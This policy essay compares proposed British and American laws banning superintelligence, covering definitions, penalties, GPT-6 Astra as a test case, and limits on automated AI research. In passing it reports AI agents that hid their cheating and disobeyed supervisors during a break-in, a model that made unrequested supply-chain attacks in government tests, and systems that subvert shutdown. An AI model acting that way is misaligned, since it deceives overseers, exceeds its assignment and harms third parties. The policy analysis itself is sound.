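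Inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and test AI systems. They could also forbid a company to watch a test or keep the detailed results, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity if it was probably breaking the law and the activity might contribute to superintelligence. An emergency order could stop a company that had broken no rule, if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level. Emergency orders would last at most six months, and the Home Secretary would have to explain any renewal to Parliament, but ordinary suspension notices would have no maximum length.

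ControlAI's draft also has some mistakes that matter. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions cites the wrong subsection, which creates no offence, so on a literal reading the main rule on skills would have no penalty of its own. A parliamentary committee could easily correct that, but the act's timetable would need more thought. Most of the act would take effect three months after it became law, but the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme that protects people who report their own accidents. For up to three months, an engineer who discovered an accidental breach would have good reason not to report it.

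### The American ban, pause and department

The permanent part of the American bill would prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban seems to have narrowed during September. When the sponsors announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, the ban also covered systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The later release lists that ability among those that a new department would have developers remove, so a company whose model resists being switched off might be able to repair the model instead of having to destroy it.

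The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. That is half of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so a company would break the law by repeating GPT-4's training run. It is also ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training. If the number of operations needed fell each year at the rate Aguirre cites from image recognition, developers could match a 10²⁵ run with a tenth of the operations after about two and a half years. The threshold would therefore suit a short pause much better than a long one.

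The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need the government's permission to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and its approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

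An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. States usually charter American companies, so a federal order to cancel a charter would probably end up in court. According to Tom's Guide, the government could also take assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

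Dissolution is a stronger deterrent than the British fine. A company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion would face a fine of up to £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. Directors who thought superintelligence would be worth trillions might accept that. But a British court would also have to confiscate the model's weights, along with the data, code and hardware used to make it, and then order them destroyed unless investigators needed them. The company would then lose the model it had risked the fine to build, unless someone had kept a copy.

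### Who could go to prison, and for what

ControlAI's British draft exposes many more people to prosecution. Anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it. An engineer who cleaned training data for a project that turned out to be illegal would have a defence only if she could show that she did not intend to take part in such a project, could not reasonably have known what it was, and took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part. A court would have to consider her seniority and level of control when sentencing her, but not when deciding whether she was guilty.

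By contrast, the American prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unconnected with a company, who violate the law "recklessly", according to Tom's Guide. The engineer would probably not be at risk, but her chief executive might be. American courts usually take recklessness to mean consciously disregarding a risk. If they read the bill that way, prosecutors would need evidence of what the executive knew, which is harder to get than evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done. The American approach seems fairer to junior staff, but the British one gives them a stronger reason to refuse the work or report it. The British draft would also make reporting easier, since it calls for anonymous channels and immunity for people who report in good faith.

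Neither bill seems to treat funding as a separate crime. Under the British bill, an investor who knowingly funded a superintelligence project could be guilty of facilitating it. A court could also consider funding decisions when judging whether someone outside the country had directed work inside it. Someone who only held shares in the company would face less legal risk.

The two bills differ more clearly on possession. The American bill would forbid acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it, according to Tom's Guide. ControlAI's draft British bill has no offence of acquiring or distributing it. A thief who copied the weights of a superintelligence and left them on a disk would not clearly break the proposed British law until he ran the system or helped someone else develop one. This is a serious gap because weights are files that people can copy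 in full. The American penalties would also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules, so someone who tried and failed to buy a superintelligence could be liable.

The two bills use different tests for what stays lawful. Suppose one company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a translation model, and another uses 10²³ to train a small agent that breaks into networks by itself. The American pause would stop the translation model because its training uses too much computation, but the British bill would let its developer continue if it followed the precautions. The hacking agent's makers could face life in prison in Britain. Its training uses only a hundredth of the computation that would trigger the American pause, though the American bill's other restrictions on dangerous capabilities might cover it.

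The British law would apply only to projects that do a substantial part of their technical, computational, operational or organisational work in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would still be covered if it only rented computers in Texas, but not if it moved the whole project abroad. This is one reason both bills call for international agreements.

### Who could change the rules

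Both bills impose outright bans, without the 2025 statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition. Even if scientists agreed that they could build superintelligence safely and the public approved, the bans would stay in force until legislators repealed them. The American bill also includes a moratorium on large training runs.

ControlAI's draft would make it easier for British ministers to tighten the rules than to relax them. The Home Secretary could add precursor skills or research goals if both Houses of Parliament approved, and could add resources unless either House objected. The Home Secretary could not remove compute, the four original skills or automated AI research, but one who disliked the law could still weaken it by prescribing undemanding precautions.

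In the United States, the pause would be much easier to undo than the ban. A president hostile to the bill could end the pause by appointing a head of the new department who quickly issued lenient rules. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving the department without a head. Congress could limit both tactics by writing minimum standards and a deadline into the act.

The bills also differ on diplomacy. British ministers would have a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban, limits on precursors, inspections, and ways to pressure countries that stayed out. They would have to hold a ministerial meeting at least every six months, involve the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and report to Parliament every year. A court could check whether the meetings took place, but nobody can compel other countries to agree.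 The American bill would make it national policy to seek a global ban and name export controls as one means of doing so. The United States has more leverage than Britain because other countries depend on American companies for many of the most advanced AI chips.

### The British government's refusal

Labour took power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out. More than a year later, the government had still not introduced a bill. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and borrowed the Brexit campaign's slogan, "take back control".

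The government refused to back the bill the same day, though it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a global agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

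The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier list of parliamentary supporters. Sobel wrote on PoliticsHome that the list had grown from about 20 names to more than 125 by the time of the bill, but those people had endorsed binding regulation, which could mean licensing. If everyone who signed the letter was already on the list, a little over half of the listed supporters have now asked for a ban. The rest may oppose one, or ControlAI may not have reached them in time.

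Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the stage at which MPs debate the principle of a bill, for Friday 13 November. That debate probably did not take place. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described a coming debate, led by the Plaid Cymru MP, as the first. A missed second reading would be unsurprising, because bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule go to the back of a long queue, and one MP's objection can block a bill that the House has not had time to debate. Unless the government gives it debating time, Sobel's bill will almost certainly lapse when the parliamentary session ends.

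Burnham has since moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger without accepting their remedy. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI able to build new AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027, which gives the campaigners their place on the agenda, but for a different kind of agreement. The compact's four aims are human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A company could satisfy all four and still try to build a superintelligence, if it convinced the inspectors that people would stay in control.

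### Congress after the midterms

The American bill began with poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Its supporters included employees of the companies it would restrict, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. They know the technology well and have little to gain financially from a ban, but a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

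Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Senate bill, S. 5493, and its House companion, H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres. Landes attributes those results mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so they are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

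The change of control gives the sponsors only limited help. Both bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce them. A Democratic majority could give them hearings and perhaps a vote in the House, but many Democrats may prefer licensing, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI, could veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

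## Can superintelligence be defined precisely enough to prohibit?

If Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill in January, they will have another chance to settle its central definition, which changed between their announcement on 3 September and the bill's introduction on 23 September. They can't rely on ordinary usage to define "superintelligence". In September President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That usage would cover all AI, including spam filters.

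A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has its own definition of superintelligence. It would set up a federal testing programme and ban only the release of large models by companies that refuse to take part. In Britain, Sobel proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* shows that this proposal defines superintelligence differently from his own bill to ban it.

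| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement, context paragraph | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" | Comparison with people |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of these: long autonomous operation in open-ended settings; performance that matches or exceeds people's in most domains or tasks; a potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control | Comparison and harm together |
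| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or easily could after modification; or AI able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Comparison or harm |
| Sanders and Casar, release of 23 September 2026 | AI that "exceeds" people across "most domains", or can destroy or disempower humanity | Comparison or harm |
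| ControlAI's British draft | AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police | Harm |
| Sobel's data centre amendment | AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" | Harm |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Superintelligence and work that would "materially advance" toward it, with a fixed limit on training at 10²⁴ FLOP | Proxy |

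### Better than whom, and at what?

A court applying a definition that compares machines with people would have to know which people the machine must beat. The 2025 statement refers to "all humans", so at chess the machine would have to beat the world champion. The American texts refer only to human performance, which could mean that of an average adult, a competent professional or the best expert alive. A good chatbot already beats the average adult at organic chemistry but may still be unable to replace a chemist.

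Whether a model exceeds people in "most domains" also depends on how the domains are listed. If the list is mathematics, programming, physics, chemistry, writing, negotiation, teaching and management, a model that beats people at the first five exceeds them in most domains. If the four technical subjects are merged into one, the same model exceeds people in only two domains out of five and is legal. Both lists are defensible, so the statute would have to specify which one applies.

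The evidence would come from tests, ideally ones that people and machines take under the same conditions, so it would exist only once there was a model to test. Tests also contain mistakes. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. A conviction based on scores from the old version could reasonably have been challenged on appeal.

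A higher capability threshold doesn't solve this. A system that surpasses every human at AI research, hacking and persuasion, but is poor at writing novels and giving marital advice, might well fall short of "essentially all cognitive tasks". Yet it's close to what the signatories of the 2025 statement fear most. A threshold low enough to include it would also include general-purpose systems that merely do many office jobs well.

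### Able to do what harm?

Under a definition based on harm, the dull novels are irrelevant, but the only conclusive evidence is the harm itself. Before any harm occurred, a court would have to rely on expert opinion and simulated attacks, and experts who agreed about a model's skills could still disagree about whether those skills would be enough to overthrow a state.

Whether a system falls into the forbidden category also depends on the defences it would face. A system that could defeat British police and intelligence networks in 2026 might fail against better protected ones in 2028. So a model could leave the category without anybody changing it, or enter it because a government had neglected its security.

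ControlAI's British draft is wider than it looks because it requires a system to be able to act with little human direction for the four precursor skills, but not for superintelligence itself. If a hostile intelligence service used an AI to knock out police communications, with its officers choosing every target, the AI might count as a superintelligence, though most people would call it a weapon. It's also unclear whether an AI must be able to overcome all four of the listed authorities or whether evading the police would be enough. Sobel's data centre amendment addresses the first problem by including the word "autonomously". ControlAI points out that the amendment could become the first legal definition of superintelligence, though Britain would have two definitions if Parliament passed both texts.

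Definitions based on harm probably work worst against a gradual loss of control, in which ministries and companies hand over decisions one at a time because an AI system makes them better than people do. The word "displace" might be read broadly enough to cover this, but a prosecutor would struggle to show when the system became able to disempower anyone.

### Counting something else

MIRI's researchers avoid most of these arguments by limiting training compute, which an inspector can check against a company's plans before training begins. Their limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the level above which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require testing. The gap suggests that neither figure is based on a fact about where superintelligence begins. Any fixed figure also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the energy secretary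 propose a new figure, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect.

Data centre construction is another possible proxy, besides compute. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate proposal from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that quotes the 2025 statement in its findings, would stop the construction of data centres, including fixed equipment such as server racks. Construction is easy to observe, but the ban could also block a data centre that would run a hospital's scheduling software.

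Both 2026 bills also use skills as proxies. ControlAI's draft describes a precursor skill as one in which greater proficiency is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. The American bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Skills are more closely tied to the danger than computing operations are. But a regulator has to test a model for skills, whereas the main advantage of compute is that the evidence exists before the model does.

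### How the American definition narrowed

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, follows Hawley and Blumenthal's phrasing so closely that somebody probably copied it. But Hawley and Blumenthal had required three characteristics at once. Sanders and Casar kept only the comparison with people and loosened "most domains or tasks" to "a broad range".

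The word "match" caused a bigger problem. As Roll Call explains, superintelligence generally means AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical system that could equal human reasoning. A system that only matched people across a broad range of tasks would be AGI at most. On a plain reading, the summary therefore banned general AI under another name. Sanders's office seems to have meant something narrower, since its statement that day, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

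By 23 September, the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted had dropped "match" and replaced "a broad range" with "most domains". The summary had included systems able to disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government, but the release mentions only overthrowing it. The omission matters because a competent disinformation campaign could undermine a government.

Accounts of the bill's text match the release on the main point. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks". The words "or tasks" again make it unclear what to count, because medicine is one domain but includes thousands of tasks. On harm, both Stan and the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times describe a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment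 of humanity, which is a stricter test than being able to help with it.

The release doesn't repeat the phrase about systems that "can easily be modified". Legislators should want to keep it, because without it a company could stay outside the definition by leaving out a component that any customer could easily add.

Even with the narrower wording, Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is stronger against the precursor characteristics than against the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors write in their release that models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. AI systems already deceive, too. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging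 Face in July tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors.

How much this matters depends on whether the bill bans such traits or treats them as warning signs. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display the characteristics, which Casar highlighted to reporters. Stan reports that the bill's official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. In that case, a company whose model has the trait gets an inspection. But if the trait itself is forbidden, much of the industry may already be in violation, and Schlangen is right.

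### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar published their summary. The model is a good test case because reasonable people could disagree about it.

GPT-6 Astra's best-known results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions) and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

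In mathematics, Astra scored 97.6% that month on the 43 hardest FrontierMath problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A grader can check the answers to these problems. The results show little about whether Astra can choose problems worth solving, and nothing about whether it can run a company.

The evidence on harm is more worrying. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The British government's AI Security Institute then tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others relied on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, as The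 Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

Astra almost certainly doesn't meet the 2025 statement's definition of superintelligence. People still beat it at unfamiliar puzzles under the standard conditions, and nobody has shown that it outperforms the best humans at essentially everything else. Whether it meets the definition in the institute's launch release is more debatable, because that definition covers only "most cognitive tasks".

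The summary of 3 September probably covered Astra. Mathematics, programming, puzzles and hacking make a fairly broad range, and Astra only had to match people at them. OpenAI could cite the 62.7%, but a prosecutor would cite the 99.9%, because swapping one harness for another is among the easiest modifications to make. Sanders and Casar may have proposed banning Astra as a superintelligence on the day it went on sale.

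The case is much closer under the wording of 23 September. If "human" means an average adult, Astra exceeds human performance at most things people do at a keyboard. If it means an expert, the prosecution would need results from law, medicine, management and dozens of other fields, which a few famous benchmarks wouldn't supply. The clause on disempowering humanity doesn't seem to apply, since breaking into simulated networks falls far short of that.

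Hawley and Blumenthal's three-part test is hard to apply because nobody has said how long a "long stretch" of autonomous work is. METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, warned in May that its figures become unreliable above 16 hours (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The part about self-modification would be easy to meet, because the system need only "potentially" have an ability that "could plausibly" circumvent control. Whether Astra met the test would therefore depend on whether it matches people in most domains. Meeting it would have little effect, because the duties in that bill depend on the 10²⁶ threshold.

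Under the British draft, a prosecutor would argue that an AI capable of unrequested attacks on software supply chains can seriously damage national security by getting round the police. OpenAI would reply that the system it sells includes the filters. The draft doesn't mention easy modification, so a court would have to decide whether "AI system" means the bare model or the finished product, and the verdict could depend on that alone.

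The prosecutor might have a stronger case for the offence of improving a precursor skill, since Astra completed the attacks more than four times as often as its predecessor. The defence could reasonably reply that a model that carries out an attack in 6.3% of runs already has the ability, and that part of the increase may reflect a greater inclination to attack without being asked.

MIRI's compute limit gives the clearest result. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 used 20 times the permitted amount, and Astra, a flagship model released three years later, almost certainly exceeded the limit too. The limit therefore covers both models, although nobody thinks GPT-4 is superintelligent.

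### Finding out afterwards

OpenAI could not have known any of those scores when it planned Astra's training, because developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it. If the law forbids *developing* a system with a certain ability, the company may have developed one before anyone could know it had that ability.

Tests during training help, because the company can stop when the scores get too high. But some abilities appear only after the weights are final. Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same day. Suppose a customer writes a better harness a year after release and, with the same weights, the system outperforms people in most domains. It is unclear whether the customer has developed a superintelligence or the original company did so a year earlier without noticing.

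ControlAI's draft deals with part of this problem. When judging recklessness, a court would have to consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the developer ignored warnings or test results. The draft would also protect people who report their own accidents, but only if they had taken the prescribed precautions. These rules seem a sensible way to treat a company after an unwelcome surprise, but they don't help anyone decide beforehand whether to start the run.

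### Replies from the defenders of a ban

Defenders of a ban can reply that the legal limit doesn't have to be exactly where superintelligence begins. An exact definition of I. J. Good's hypothetical ultraintelligent machine wouldn't make it any safer, and legislators could set the limit far enough below superintelligence that an unexpected jump in capability would still be harmless. MIRI takes this approach.

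The difficulty is that the margin has to be large enough to cover both how much tests understate ability and how much a new model can gain on the last one. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but its scores can illustrate how large that margin might be. Astra's two scores differ by about 37 points, so a test with the wrong harness can understate ability by that much. The best verified score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Astra then gained another 32.5 points in six weeks. If a system became dangerous at 100, a safe line would be at about 100 − 37 − 32.5, or roughly 30. Claude Opus 5 was at about that level in July, when almost nobody was calling it a superintelligence.

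A margin that wide amounts to a ban on frontier models. MIRI's researchers accept this openly. It is harder for ControlAI and Casar to accept, because they want to leave most development alone. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He and ControlAI could choose a smaller margin, but they would have to trust the tests more.

Liability for intent avoids the timing problem almost completely, because a company that raises money to build superintelligence leaves evidence in its pitch to investors before it buys any chips. Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs. A law against such projects would at least deter open recruitment and investment. But companies can change their vocabulary, and a prosecutor would still have to show that what the engineers intended to build meets the legal definition. If they say they wanted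 an automated chemist, the court would have to return to the argument about domains and tasks.

Courts also routinely apply vague legal terms. In England, driving is dangerous if it falls "far below" what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and causing a death that way can bring a life sentence. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under an antitrust law that prohibited unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on correctly judging a matter of degree.

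This is a good answer to the claim that a criminal law must have a numerical threshold. It's weaker for superintelligence than for driving, because jurors know cars well enough to judge what a particular driver did. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that made judges estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime, but accepted that juries can apply words like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A ban on recklessly ignoring test results looks acceptable by that standard, but a ban on building something with "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity looks more like the clause the Court struck down, since the jury would have to imagine a catastrophe and decide whether the machine could have caused it.

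A regulator could remove some of the uncertainty by ruling on projects in advance. According to Roll Call, the new American department would require companies to submit plans before they start development. If approval also protected a company from prosecution under the permanent ban, a vague definition would mostly just delay developers. ControlAI's draft has no such procedure, so a British engineer would have to decide for herself whether her work was legal, and a jury could later disagree.

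## Where would the line fall for self-improving systems and unbounded agents?

The British engineer would have particular trouble with the crime of automating AI research in ControlAI's draft. The leading developers already use AI for much of their research, so her legal position depends on how much of the work AI may do before the law treats the research as automated. Campaigners and legislators have set very different limits, and the sponsors of the American bill have described their rule in more than one way.

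### From automated tuning to a closed loop

The ways in which AI takes part in AI research form a rough ladder, with people deciding less at each step.

Automated tuning is at the bottom of the scale. Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. They can have a program train fifty small networks with different settings and keep the best one. People choose which settings to vary and what counts as best. Researchers have worked this way for decades.

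Code assistance comes next. An engineer describes a change to the training software, and a language model writes it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it measures who wrote the code, which can differ from who decided what the code should do. An 80% share also doesn't make research five times as fast, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 64% as long as before (60% + 4%), a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

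Models also produce training data. A developer can have a strong model write solutions to mathematics problems, discard the wrong ones and train a new model on the rest. A developer can also have one model grade another's answers in place of human raters. In both cases, one AI's output directly shapes another's weights, although people still choose the problems and the grading standard.

At the next stage, agents run experiments under supervision. A researcher asks whether a new mix of training data would help, and an agent writes the code, starts the training runs, fixes whatever crashes and reports the results. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached this stage. By the company's own measurement, its "automated research intern" does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security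 reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research centre GovAI, describes this as work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision, and puts the share five months earlier at 1%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a blind spot that the models share could affect both the research and the rating.

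The most advanced form of self-improvement is a closed loop, in which AI systems choose, design and train their successors without people, and the successors do the same. In May, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that people were still involved, though design cycles were getting shorter. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would not create a closed loop if people still decided which of its findings went into the next model.

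### What each ban would make illegal

The table compares *A Narrow Path*, the American bill and a hypothetical ban on closed loops alone. The bill restricts systems by what they can do, so its column shows whether a system able to work at that level would be illegal.

| Use of AI in research | What people still decide | *A Narrow Path* | Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban on closed loops only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
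| Automated tuning | What to vary and what counts as better | Mostly legal | Probably legal | Legal |
| Code assistance | What to build and whether to accept the code | Legal if trivial | Arguable | Legal |
| AI-generated training data | Which tasks and grading standards to use | Probably illegal | Arguable | Legal |
| Supervised experiments | The question and what the results mean | Illegal | Probably illegal | Legal |
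| Projects that agents lead | The general direction | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Closed loop | Nothing | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

*A Narrow Path* would forbid AI from playing a major role in improving AI, with an exception for trivial help. Automated tuning would be exempt mainly because ControlAI limits the rule to systems produced by mathematical optimisation, and programmers usually write tuning software by hand. Code assistance was easier to call trivial in 2024, when the plan came out, than it is at a company where a model writes four-fifths of the code. By their own figures, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop much of what they now do.

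The American bill goes further in one respect, because it appears to ban systems with "precursor" traits rather than only treating those traits as warning signs. Earlier accounts left this unclear, but the text Reason quotes is fairly clear. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system that displays any of six listed traits. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development, or to "greatly accelerate" it.

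Because the clause is about capacity, a developer could not comply by promising to keep its model away from research. It would have to remove the model's ability to do research. That ability consists largely of programming, statistics and persistence with failed experiments, so a model without it would also be much less useful for ordinary software work. A bakery that ran a model with this ability on its own computer to plan deliveries would possess a banned system, although the prison terms apply only to reckless violations.

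The words "greatly accelerate" leave some room for argument. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts that METR spent three months inside Anthropic. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI accounted for 60% of the increase, progress without it would have run at 1.4 times the old rate, which would mean AI sped up the work by about 43%. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But as Reason points out, the bill also covers systems that can "automate" research, and its sponsors say that today's models can do so.

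Casar tends to describe the rule more narrowly than the bill does. In a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, he says the bill would halt the capacity for AI to develop new AI "instead of humans", which suggests agent-led projects. On a press call, he said it targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input, which is the closed loop. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

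In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would restrict it until people have better control of it. He will soon have to choose how much the bill covers. If it copied the precursor clause, it would be a broad bill that outlawed today's leading models. If it banned only closed loops, companies would have little to give up, which might help attract the Republican votes he hopes for.

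A ban on closed loops would begin to apply only at the most dangerous moment. According to GovAI, only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after full automation, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If AI then progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a regulator that took six months to investigate and obtain a court order would allow five years' worth of progress at today's rate.

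The loop might also speed up slowly or stall. Chip shortages, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could all hold it back, and a late ban might then come in time. In a survey of 25 AI experts reported by Semafor, 23 thought an intelligence explosion could follow once AI does AI research, and 20 saw a "severe and urgent" risk. The sample is small, and agreeing that something could happen is a fairly weak commitment. The survey is still a reason to draw the legal line some distance short of a closed loop, which requires a test for partial automation.

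### Four possible tests

The red line on self-improvement that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024 relied on human approval. Such a rule lets harmless work continue once someone approves it, but the approval can become a formality. If agents propose 1,200 changes a day, one reviewer working eight hours has 24 seconds for each, and may well spend them reading a summary that another AI wrote. Inspectors could slip deliberately bad changes among the real ones to see whether the reviewer rejects them. This would expose a reviewer who doesn't read the proposals, but it would do much less about one who reads them carefully and doesn't understand them.

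A line based on the share of AI research that is automated looks more objective. Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others have proposed that frontier companies report this share, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Companies would also report their pace of progress, how they divide their research spending, and their use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. Pachocki and Clark signed the proposal in a personal capacity.

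This seems sensible as a reporting duty, but its effect as a legal limit would depend heavily on what inspectors count. A 50% cap on automation would put Anthropic in breach if they counted code, but comfortably within the law if they counted the projects that Claude leads. A company near the limit could hire people for routine jobs it would otherwise automate, which would lower its automated share without slowing the dangerous work. Two academics who used agents for nearly everything could break the law even if their budget was far too small to build anything dangerous.

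A fixed share could also go out of date before it became law. Anthropic's figure rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which means the ratio of AI-led work to all other work grew about 35-fold. If the ratio kept growing at that pace, the share would pass 50% about six weeks later, which is very little time for a legislature, and 90% roughly three months after that. However, two measurements don't establish a trend, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

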